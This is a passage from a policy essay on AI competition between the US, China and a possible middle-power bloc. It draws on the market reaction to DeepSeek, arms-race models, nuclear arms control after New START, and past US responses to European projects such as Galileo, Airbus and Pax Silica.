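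The shrinking gap is Abiri's strongest evidence, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. A leader whose rival catches up that quickly has less room to be careful, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows. Abiri makes a good case that deregulating won't secure a lasting lead, but a government worried about falling behind next year may not be persuaded.

The European Union is a useful test because it has an unusually broad AI law and many of its members are candidates for a bloc. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive.

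Late standards would be a reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals. The competitiveness argument is closer to what Abiri describes, and he cites the Commission's 2025 plan to make Europe a "global leader" in AI as an example of competitive thinking. Still, the EU delayed these duties without repealing them, and they mostly concern how organisations use AI. Other parts of the Act cover the general-purpose models that a frontier-building bloc would train. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that Europe would give up frontier safety rules. But the EU made this concession when it had little at stake in frontier AI, and a bloc that had just spent tens of billions of dollars on a model would have a stronger motive to loosen the rules covering it.

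### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone could download it. The company claimed that training had cost $5.6 million. Within a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the American App Store, and US shares had lost more than $1 trillion. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025).

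On Monday of that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "impressive", welcomed the competition and promised to "pull up" (bring forward) "some releases". By Thursday he was calling the excitement "wildly overstated" and saying that OpenAI had reached the same capability level long before, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*. On Friday he admitted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years.

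Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the most direct evidence that a laggard can speed up a leader, but it's hard to find a release that moved. OpenAI launched its o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January, eleven days after R1, which was roughly when Altman had already said it would come out. Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* notes that he had promised the model for "around the end of January" when he previewed it in late 2024. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he repeated that it was a couple of weeks away.

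The spending plans also came too early to be a response to the panic. Trump had announced Stargate, a private project to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, days before share prices crashed. Altman used the occasion to argue for more computing power, but he already wanted it. In the same message that promised faster releases, he wrote that OpenAI would mostly "continue executing our research roadmap", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*.

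DeepSeek had a more visible influence on how OpenAI presented and priced its models. With o3-mini, OpenAI gave users of its free service a reasoning model for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). OpenAI had already set the release date, but it may have made the model free in response to a rival that charged nothing. A week later, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning. R1 already showed its own, so this looks like imitation.

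DeepSeek probably sped up OpenAI's move towards open models, but OpenAI might have made it anyway. Asked on 31 January whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that this was not the top priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). By April OpenAI was planning a model whose weights outsiders could use and modify. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the explanation, because business customers also wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models.

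Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw little reason for the leaders to change course. In remarks quoted by BGR, he estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost in line with the industry's normal progress. He and Altman both had a commercial interest in playing down a cheaper rival. But if Amodei was right, R1 created a business problem for the leading laboratories and gave them little reason to change their research.

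### Faster is not always less careful

An entrant can change either how quickly leaders release models or how carefully they test them without changing the other. The public evidence from early 2025 is mostly about products, prices and infrastructure, and none of the changes described above shows OpenAI testing its models less. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to announce that it has shortened its tests.

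Some of the changes had mixed effects on safety. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that a fuller display of a model's reasoning can help researchers find errors and biases. It also gives rivals more material for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI was already investigating whether DeepSeek had copied its models this way. Open weights likewise let outsiders study a model more closely, but the developer can't recall it if someone finds a dangerous use.

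The political reaction was also mixed. The American law firm Mintz (2025) reported that lawmakers and companies were calling for tighter chip export controls and clearer federal AI standards, and it thought DeepSeek had cast doubt on the new administration's hands-off approach. Tighter controls would slow the competitor that is behind, and clearer standards might make the leaders more careful, so in principle such a scare could improve safety.

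That hope now looks optimistic, given that the House voted to block state regulation four months later. But DeepSeek mainly gave supporters of deregulation a vivid example for an argument they were already making. Trump had signed an order on 23 January, four days before the market crash, that treated existing AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership.

### Why Mistral caused less alarm

France's Mistral was also a late entrant with open models, but it has never caused a comparable panic. Altman described DeepSeek as "the first surprise or new competitor to OpenAI in quite a while", although Mistral had been releasing models since 2023. OpenAI may have responded to Mistral in ways nobody reported, so this compares only visible reactions.

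The combination of a short lag and a low price explains the difference better than openness alone, because both companies let developers download their models. DeepSeek offered R1 for free only months after OpenAI released similar reasoning models, which were still available only to paying customers. A much worse model would have taken few of OpenAI's customers even if it were free, and a good one at the same price would have been an ordinary competitor. DeepSeek threatened both OpenAI's prices and investors' belief that frontier AI required enormous spending. Because R1 was open, other companies could also run it themselves, which made the threat harder to contain.

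Nationality mattered too. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, responded to that week's events by saying the company's mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race". Investors might have panicked just as much about an equally cheap French model, but American officials would probably have talked less about winning. We can't tell how much each factor contributed from only two companies.

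A follower bloc could speed up the race even if it stayed behind the frontier. If it gave away good models a few months after the leaders released theirs, it would resemble DeepSeek and could push the leaders to cut prices and release products sooner. It would put less pressure on them if it lagged further behind or kept its models for its members' public services. The cheap, open models that would help poorer countries most are also the most likely to provoke a response from the leaders.

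### Does the existing race already set the pace?

One reply to these worries is that the leaders are already racing as fast as they can, so a third competitor can't speed them up much. The DeepSeek episode offers some support for this, since Stargate and o3-mini were both under way before the panic, and talk of beating China began even earlier. The reaction to DeepSeek was the strongest to any laggard in recent years, but it was partly a reaction to China, so it shows less about how the United States would respond to a group of allies.

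Competition within the United States may matter just as much. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best software on several measures. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before, and that they meant telling staff to drop less important work and concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). This is a clearer case of a rival changing what a laboratory works on than the DeepSeek episode, and the rival was an American company that had moved ahead. A bloc that trailed both companies would probably not have the same effect.

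The reply is fairly convincing while everyone is racing, but much less so if the leaders try to slow down. A follower seven to ten months behind could catch up during a one-year pause if it maintained its pace without new American models to learn from. The leaders would then have to include it in the pause or accept that it might overtake them.

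## What do nuclear rivalries among three powers show?

For most of the nuclear age, Washington and Moscow built their forces mainly against each other, while Britain, France and China kept much smaller arsenals. China has expanded its arsenal quickly since about 2020, and strategists disagree about whether three large nuclear powers are necessarily less stable than two. A middle-power AI bloc would raise the same question if it came close to catching up with the leaders in AI.

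### Why three rivals might be less stable than two

The main argument is arithmetical. Two rivals can both feel secure if they have equal forces. With three, each has to allow for the other two joining against it, so a cautious government wants as many weapons as both its rivals put together. If the three arsenals are *x*, *y* and *z*, the governments want:

*x* ≥ *y* + *z*, *y* ≥ *x* + *z* and *z* ≥ *x* + *y*

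Adding these up gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2(*x* + *y* + *z*), which is possible only if nobody has any weapons. At most one government can be satisfied at a time, so at least two have a reason to keep building.

A treaty runs into the same problem. Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once* summarises an analysis by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who argue that Washington cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it. If all three deployed 1,550 warheads, the United States would face a combined 3,100. Nelson and O'Hanlon also argue that Moscow and Beijing will not accept limits that keep their combined forces below America's.

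Shifting alliances add to the uncertainty. *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) compares several patterns of alliance. When each country fears that the other two will combine against it, the race grows without limit. When two countries openly ally against the third, the weaker side builds weapons until it is close to parity, and then the race settles. An open alliance makes the race more stable in this model because every country knows which forces to add together.

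Some strategists also borrow from physics, where the motion of three bodies is much harder to predict than that of two. In *The Terror of Threes in the Heavens and on Earth* by Broad (2023), one scientist calls the three-sided nuclear standoff "much less resilient" than the two-sided one. The comparison with physics is weak evidence because states, unlike planets, can negotiate.

### Why matching may be unnecessary

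The arithmetic matters only if a government needs to match its rivals' combined arsenals. Sceptics say it doesn't, because a state can deter an attacker that has many more warheads if it has enough second-strike forces. These are weapons that can survive an attack and hit back, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) take this view in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*.

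The number of warheads a state thinks it needs depends largely on what it plans to target. If the United States aims at its rivals' nuclear weapons, every new Chinese missile is a new target, so American planners want more warheads. China then has a reason to build more missiles, because it worries that its forces might not survive an attack. If the United States needs only to be able to retaliate, a new Chinese missile adds no target. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton argues that rivals' weapons are too hard to destroy for targeting them to bring much benefit, and that targeting them feeds an arms race.

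However, the United States cannot simply switch to a small force aimed at cities, because its policy rules out deterrence by targeting civilians. This rule is a "hidden driver" of the size of the arsenal, according to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The force must be able to destroy its targets even after absorbing an enemy's strike.

American experts therefore disagree about how many warheads deterrence requires. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), Weaver concludes that deterring Russia and China at the same time may take more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that the last American-Russian treaty allowed. But according to another Atlantic Council analysis, officials under President Obama thought about a third fewer, or roughly 1,000, would be enough. Their estimate predates most of China's build-up, so it is a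 weaker guide to today.

Even so, Project Atom, an exercise that compared several experts' proposed strategies, found agreement that the United States does not need to match the combined Russian and Chinese arsenals (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2023). A third nuclear power may still raise American requirements, but by less than adding the two rivals' arsenals together would imply.

The sceptics' argument also depends on second-strike forces staying safe. If a rival could find submarines or shoot down most of the missiles they fired, the size of each arsenal would matter again.

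### When does a third state make an arms race unstable?

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a set of equations that show how a third state could tip a stable race into an unstable one. Each state adds arms in proportion *k* to its rivals' arms. It also holds back in proportion *a* to its own, because arms are expensive. A constant, *g*, stands for grievances that lead a state to arm even if its rivals have nothing:

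change in a state's arms = *k* × rivals' arms − *a* × own arms + *g*

Now suppose there are *n* identical states, each with arms *x*. Each one faces *n* − 1 rivals, so the equation becomes:

change in each state's arms = [(*n* − 1)*k* − *a*] × *x* + *g*

The race settles only if *a* is greater than (*n* − 1)*k*. Otherwise, each increase provokes more building than the cost discourages.

With *k* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, two states face a pull towards more arms of 0.3 and a restraint of 0.5, so the race settles at 50 units of arms each. A third identical state raises the pull to 0.6, so the race never settles and arms eventually grow by about 10% per unit of time. Each state is as hostile and as careful with money as before, but has one more rival to react to.

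This result depends on the first two states reacting to the newcomer as strongly as they react to each other. If they ignore it, their own equations don't change and they stay at 50 each. The newcomer still reacts to both of them and settles at 80. The same equations give these results for weaker reactions:

| How strongly the first two react to the third | First two settle at | Third settles at |
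|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 each | 80 |
| 0.05 | 79 each | 114 |
| 0.1 | 150 each | 200 |
| 0.3 | Never settle | Never settles |

The tipping point is a reaction strength of about 0.17, a little over half the strength with which the first two powers react to each other. At 0.1, well below that point, the race stays stable, but the first two powers end up with three times as many arms as they would have had without the newcomer.

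A third state can also keep its own forces fixed. If it holds 20 units and the other two react to it at the full strength of 0.3, they settle at 80 units each, up from 50. The third state raises the level of the race once, but it can't make the race unstable because it doesn't respond to their increases.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a weak newcomer is harmless because the leader considers only the runner-up. But in Richardson's equations, a newcomer of any size can be dangerous if the leaders react to it and it reacts to them.

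Richardson's equations are too simple to predict what governments will do. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) points out that the states in them respond mechanically instead of making choices. In Fearon's model, two equal states choose whether to build and whether to attack. They may stop building once a sudden burst of arming would no longer give either side enough of an advantage. This is similar to the sceptics' point about second strikes, because both arguments allow a race to end without the rivals matching each other's arsenals.

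### Has China's build-up changed American numbers?

LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) gives estimates for January 2026 by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm:

| State | Total warheads | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | No figure given |
| Britain | 225 | No figure given |

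The Russian and American totals include retired warheads. Without those, the United States has about 3,700 and Russia more than 4,300, according to Federation of American Scientists figures in Mediafax's *NBC News*. In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the Chinese total at about 600, with more in production. China therefore has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States. The Pentagon thinks the Chinese total could pass 1,000 by 2030, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*.

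American deployments did not rise during 2025, while China added about 20 warheads to its total. A treaty with Russia still capped American forces, so these figures don't show whether the United States was ignoring China or how it would have reacted if it had been free to build.

The US has shown signs of reacting since the treaty expired in February. The US Air Force said that, if ordered, it could put more warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each. It could also return to nuclear duty the 30 B-52H bombers that are configured only for conventional weapons. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* links these options to the need to deter China as well as Russia. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines, but the report is brief, and Il Giornale describes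 this only as something the navy could do.

Nuclear plans have changed more clearly than weapon numbers. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, Colby (2026) said in August that the Pentagon was reviewing its guidance on how to use nuclear weapons and would not repeat its usual review of nuclear policy. According to Mediafax, the new strategy would give more weight to short-range weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. A congressional source complained to NBC News that the study contradicted President Trump's wish for more nuclear capabilities, so a third rival has not simply created demand for more of every nuclear capability.

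Russia's deployed force has grown for four years in a row, to its highest level since 2017. China is probably not the reason, because the two governments are partners. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Russia was supporting the Chinese build-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia's war in Ukraine and its hostility to NATO are more plausible explanations.

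China has therefore changed American nuclear planning, and since February it may have begun to change the size of American nuclear forces. There is no comparable sign that it has changed Russia's planning or forces. The effect is smaller than the arithmetic of three-way parity predicts, but the United States has had less than a year to respond without a cap on its forces.

### What ended New START?

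China's effect on treaties is easier to see. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. SIPRI's deployed totals are higher than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in more than fifty years.

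American officials blamed the lack of a replacement largely on China's absence. Rubio said real arms control was "impossible" without China because of its fast-growing stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026).

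But the treaty was already weakened for reasons that had little to do with China. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though he promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

Washington could also have kept those limits without Chinese agreement. Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same and avoided steps that would upset the balance, such as expanding its missile defences. Trump called the idea "good" but did not take it up. China's build-up gave the United States a strong argument for refusing, but Trump could have accepted and used the year to negotiate with Beijing.

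The wider talks that Washington wanted have produced little. American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, but China's ambassador had ruled out joining three-way negotiations, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a three-way summit in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no limits or timetable, and Putin said that it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

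The gap in arsenal size explains much of the difficulty. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return. If his account is right, China asked about a cut that would still leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing" to do.

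China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat that condition, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. An omission from a speech is thin evidence of a new policy, but this one is a hopeful sign of the sort that negotiators look for.

An agreement could also freeze forces at their current size instead of setting equal limits. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes such a freeze for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze avoids the problem of three-way parity because no country has to match another. But it would leave China with a sixth of America's usable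 warheads, which Beijing has little reason to accept while it is catching up.

The growth of China's arsenal has thus damaged the prospects for a treaty while barely changing the American and Russian arsenals. China already had nuclear weapons when Washington and Moscow signed their first limits in 1972 and when they signed New START, so the presence of a third nuclear power did not by itself prevent agreement. Since New START, China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600, and it is still growing. Relations between Washington and Moscow also collapsed in those years, so China's buildup can explain only part of the damage to treaty prospects.

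### Why British and French forces mattered less

Britain and France together have 515 warheads, not far short of China's 620. Moscow has long wanted to count these warheads on the American side because both countries are American allies. Yet it signed a series of agreements with Washington that left them out, including the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

The British and French forces did not stop the superpowers from reducing their arsenals either. Since the 1980s, the American and Russian stockpiles have shrunk by about 80%, according to Adevărul, while Britain and France remained nuclear powers. Moscow may have kept some extra warheads because of them, but any such effect was too small to prevent these cuts. For the treaties up to New START, British and French forces do not seem to have had much effect on either the prospects of agreement or the size of the superpowers'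 arsenals.

The small size of the two countries' arsenals is the obvious explanation. When each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads, a few hundred more on one side made little difference. The countries' alignment probably helped too. Moscow already planned for a war against NATO as a whole, so it faced one known coalition, as in the calmer version of Hunter's model. For decades neither country tried to catch up with the superpowers, so they resemble the third state that keeps its arms fixed.

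Both conditions are now weaker. The two large arsenals are much smaller than they were, so 515 warheads matter more. In March 2026, President Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* (2026). Britain has raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and no longer reveals how many it deploys.

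The Kremlin now says it will not agree to a new strategic weapons treaty that ignores British and French forces. It has dropped similar demands before, so this may be a negotiating position. But the demand is more reasonable than it used to be. A government can more easily leave a third force out of a treaty if it knows that force's size and expects it not to change.

This history is mildly encouraging for an AI bloc. A small third force on one side need not prevent the leaders from reaching an agreement if its capabilities are known and stable. But China's case warns that a fast-growing third force can become a reason to refuse a deal long before it catches up.

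### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

AI has no settled equivalent of a second strike. A country with hidden missile submarines can let a rival build more warheads and still be safe, but having the second-best AI model offers no similar guarantee, because nobody knows whether the best model would let its owner disable the other's systems or simply keep pulling ahead. The sceptics' strongest reason for ignoring numbers therefore doesn't apply to AI. Nuclear weapons still give the United States and China some protection if they fall behind in AI, but that protection would weaken if AI made submarines easier to find.

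The arithmetic of three-way parity doesn't carry over well to AI either. Warheads add up because two arsenals can be fired at the same target, but two AI models that can each do a task don't combine into one that is twice as capable. A leader in AI therefore mostly has to stay ahead of its best rival rather than match all its rivals combined. This would change if the rivals pooled their computing power. Beijing might then see a bloc of American allies much as Moscow saw British and French forces.

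Private companies also build most frontier AI, which changes Richardson's restraint term. Warheads earn no revenue, so the cost of each one is a reason to stop. An AI model brings in revenue and investment that can pay for the next one, so growth may get easier as the AI industry expands. Governments also have less direct control over AI, because a president can order the air force to leave its missiles with one warhead each but needs laws, contracts or agreements to hold back several competing companies.

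Finally, AI capability spreads by copying, whereas France could build a hundred warheads without adding any to the Soviet arsenal. If a middle-power bloc published a strong model, American and Chinese developers could download it and learn from it the same day. A third developer can therefore strengthen both its rivals directly, even if neither feels threatened by it.

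## How would the United States and China react?

American allies have several times tried to build technology that the United States already had. Washington usually resisted the parts that affected its weapons or its companies' sales, and accepted the project when resistance failed. China has less history with such projects, though it joined one. It has also used trade to punish governments whose decisions it disliked. Both countries now lead their own AI groupings, and most of the states that might form a middle-power bloc have already joined the American one.

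### Nuclear weapons in France and Britain

In October 1957, two weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US National Security Council told the Eisenhower administration to persuade France not to build nuclear weapons. American officials feared these weapons would spread and wanted the final say over their use in a war. Charles de Gaulle sped up the French programme when he returned to power in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

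The United States then offered its allies the Multilateral Force, a fleet with crews from several NATO countries and nuclear missiles that nobody could fire without American consent. It also barred American agencies from helping France with nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. NATO never built the fleet. France left the alliance's military command in 1966 and tested nuclear ballistic missiles the next year. By 1974 the United States and its allies had formally acknowledged that the French force helped deter an attack on NATO.

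Britain had an easier time because it accepted some dependence. In 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines and to assign them to NATO except in a supreme national emergency. The contrast suggests that Washington objected less to allies having nuclear weapons than to their having them outside American arrangements.

### Symphonie and Ariane

In the late 1960s, France and West Germany planned a pair of communications satellites called Symphonie. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, they first meant the satellites to compete with Intelsat, the organisation that ran a worldwide satellite network. An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat and began with 61% of the votes, against 30% for all of Europe. In 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of the organisation's spending.

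Europe had no reliable rocket for such a satellite and needed American launches. In 1965 President Johnson directed agencies not to give help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellites. Officials softened this policy in 1967, partly because they feared strict controls would drive the Europeans to build a rival network. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also hoped that peaceful space projects would draw allied money and engineers away from nuclear weapons. In October 1968 NASA agreed to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree that it was experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch anything commercial.

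The United States made a better offer in 1970, then took much of it back. It offered to launch a European satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members voted against it. In February 1971, after lobbying by Comsat and the American aerospace industry, it decided that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, a European satellite would now need 52 votes instead of 26. In a later letter, which NASA reprinted in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, the United States confirmed that the 1970 offer no longer stood and acknowledged that the availability of launchers was the Europeans' greatest concern.

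In 1969 NASA's head, Thomas Paine, invited the Europeans to help build the Space Shuttle and a space station, hoping they would give up their "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" rocket. A 10% share of the Shuttle would have cost them about $1 billion, roughly as much as developing the rocket.

European governments eventually did some of both. In 1973 West Germany took the lead on Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the Shuttle, while France led the development of a new rocket, Ariane. Europe's earlier rocket had failed, so the Franco-German Symphonie satellites still needed an American launch. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted that the satellites would remain experimental.

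That final contract can't have caused Ariane, which European governments had approved a year earlier. The shifting conditions of the preceding years did help, by convincing governments that they could not rely on American launches. France also had its own reasons for wanting a rocket, including its quarrels with Washington, and Britain never thought independence was worth the price.

Ariane first flew in 1979, and Intelsat itself became an early customer, as Via Satellite (2026) recounts. By 1986 Ariane was the Shuttle's main competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed*. In 2007 Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches, reported that it had launched more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service. American officials had tolerated Ariane partly because they expected the Shuttle to make it obsolete, which left them less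 interested in stopping it.

### Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system, an alternative to the American GPS. In December 2001, days before European transport ministers met to discuss the €3.4 billion project, US Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to European defence ministers with concerns about its frequencies. The United States planned a new military GPS signal called the M-code, and Galileo's designers wanted to put a restricted signal in the same part of the spectrum. In a war, American forces would want to jam any navigation signals an enemy could use while keeping their own. If the two signals overlapped, jamming Galileo would also jam the M-code.

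Wolfowitz also asked whether the EU intended to add "military features", according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that Washington appeared to want to block the whole project, though General Richard Myers, America's most senior military officer, insisted that the US had only security objections. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up such projects. The European Commission complained of "unjustified US action on frequencies" but thought the two sides could find a solution, according to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. The ministers failed to agree that month but approved the money the following March.

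The United States then lobbied individual governments. A diplomatic cable published by Scoop describes a visit to Rome in July 2003, where a senior Italian official told the Americans that it was too early for high-level political intervention in the dispute. In early 2004, a State Department official was still warning that the dispute could be "highly corrosive to the transatlantic relationship", according to DW's *Frequency Plan Puts Galileo on Collision Course with GPS*.

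The EU and the United States settled in June 2004. The EU moved its restricted signal away from the M-code, and the United States stopped asking for a veto over Galileo's operations. The Space Review, which was hostile to Galileo, called the American concession meaningless and said the Europeans had given way on every major issue. But Europe kept Galileo, which has provided services since 2016.

In 2003, China had also promised to invest in Galileo. The 2004 agreement barred each side from passing the other's technology to third parties without permission. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* suggests that the United States may have insisted on this because China, India and others were investing. China later lost its place in the project and expanded its own BeiDou system to cover the whole world. It might have expanded it anyway, since it already had satellites in orbit.

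### Aircraft, defence contracts and digital rules

Airbus threatened American sales more than American security. France and West Germany launched it in 1970, when American companies dominated the airliner market. In 1992 the United States agreed to accept government loans for up to a third of the cost of developing a new aircraft. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003, and a year later the United States abandoned the agreement and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU brought its own case over American support for Boeing. The WTO eventually allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the EU to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods. By 2021, when both sides suspended the tariffs for five years, Airbus was the larger manufacturer.

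Washington has also objected to European projects that favour European suppliers. In May 2019 two senior officials warned the EU that the terms of its new European Defence Fund would shut out American companies, and hinted at similar restrictions in return. The EU kept strict conditions for companies under foreign control. In 2021 it let the United States join a separate project on moving troops across Europe, even though the dispute over funding was unsettled.

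Rules for technology companies have provoked harsher threats. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. In December the US trade representative's office named Mistral among the European companies that could face retaliation for EU digital rules. Even a coalition that only wrote AI standards could face similar threats if the standards bound American developers.

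### Why CERN was welcome

The United States helped start CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European physicists had proposed a shared laboratory in 1949, but most doubted that the Americans would help. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional research laboratories. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist, and Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science division, then won over governments and scientists across Europe. CERN came into being in 1954 with twelve founding countries.

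Konrad Seifert, who wants Europe to build a "CERN for AI", argues that Washington had strategic reasons for helping CERN. He says a large laboratory without test reactors would occupy European physicists with work other than weapons, bring West Germany back into European science and produce findings that Americans could use. Seifert calls his own essay close to propaganda, so his account of American motives is only conjecture, though it fits McNamara's later hopes for European rockets. Whatever the motives, CERN had no weapons and sold nothing that competed with an American product.

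### What predicts tolerance

| Project | Main American concern | American response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear force | Spread and control of nuclear weapons | Ban on assistance, offer of a joint fleet | France built its force and NATO accepted it |
| Symphonie | Competition for Intelsat | Launches for experimental use only | Symphonie stayed experimental and Europe built Ariane |
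| Galileo | Jamming in wartime, leaks of technology | Warnings, lobbying and negotiation | Europe moved a signal and kept the system |
| Airbus | Lost sales | Limits on subsidies, a trade case and tariffs | Truce, with Airbus ahead of Boeing |
| CERN | Little, if any | Encouragement | Europe built the laboratory |

Projects with military uses met resistance earliest, often before they had produced anything. Commercial resistance tended to start later and last longer, because a successful competitor keeps taking sales. The dispute over Galileo was the easiest to settle because engineers could make Galileo and GPS work side by side. Chinese involvement gave the United States another reason to want control over the technology, although the United States had objected to Galileo before China joined.

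A frontier AI model would do badly on most of these counts. The same system that finds weaknesses in software can help defend or attack a military network, and a good model takes customers from American companies. The June 2026 cut-off showed how quickly Washington can treat a commercial model as a security matter. There is also no obvious equivalent of moving Galileo's signal to another frequency. Strong protection against theft, and testing that American agencies could verify, might serve a similar purpose by easing fears that the model would end up in Chinese hands, but they would not reduce American companies' lost sales.

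A laboratory that published basic research on AI safety would look much more like CERN. A follower bloc would fall in between, because a model built for its members' public services would threaten fewer of American companies' sales than one that competed for their customers.

A bloc may face stronger resistance than past projects suggest. European companies could build rockets and aircraft once governments paid for them, but a bloc would still need American chips. In December 2026, Foley & Lardner's *The Growth Equity Docket Vol. 1 No. 12* reported that Congress was considering requiring individual licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, and requiring exporters to verify where such chips are. These measures are probably aimed at China, but the United States could also use them against a bloc. Even without such a difficult obstacle, Europe took six years from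 approving Ariane to its first flight.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI depends on. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short, non-binding text in which members promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. It lists "frontier foundation models" among the areas for partnership and says members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. It does not guarantee access to any particular model or number of chips.

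Pax Silica began with seven signatories and had 24 after its second summit in June 2026, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain among the members, but not Canada. At the same summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Most of the usual candidates for a middle-power bloc have therefore already joined an American one, at least formally.

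American officials have described the purpose of Pax Silica in different ways. According to LatestLY, the State Department said at the launch that it was "not about isolating others". Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* adds that Washington seems keen to keep partners out of a "digital sovereignty trap". A country that built its own models would be acting against that aim even if it avoided China entirely.

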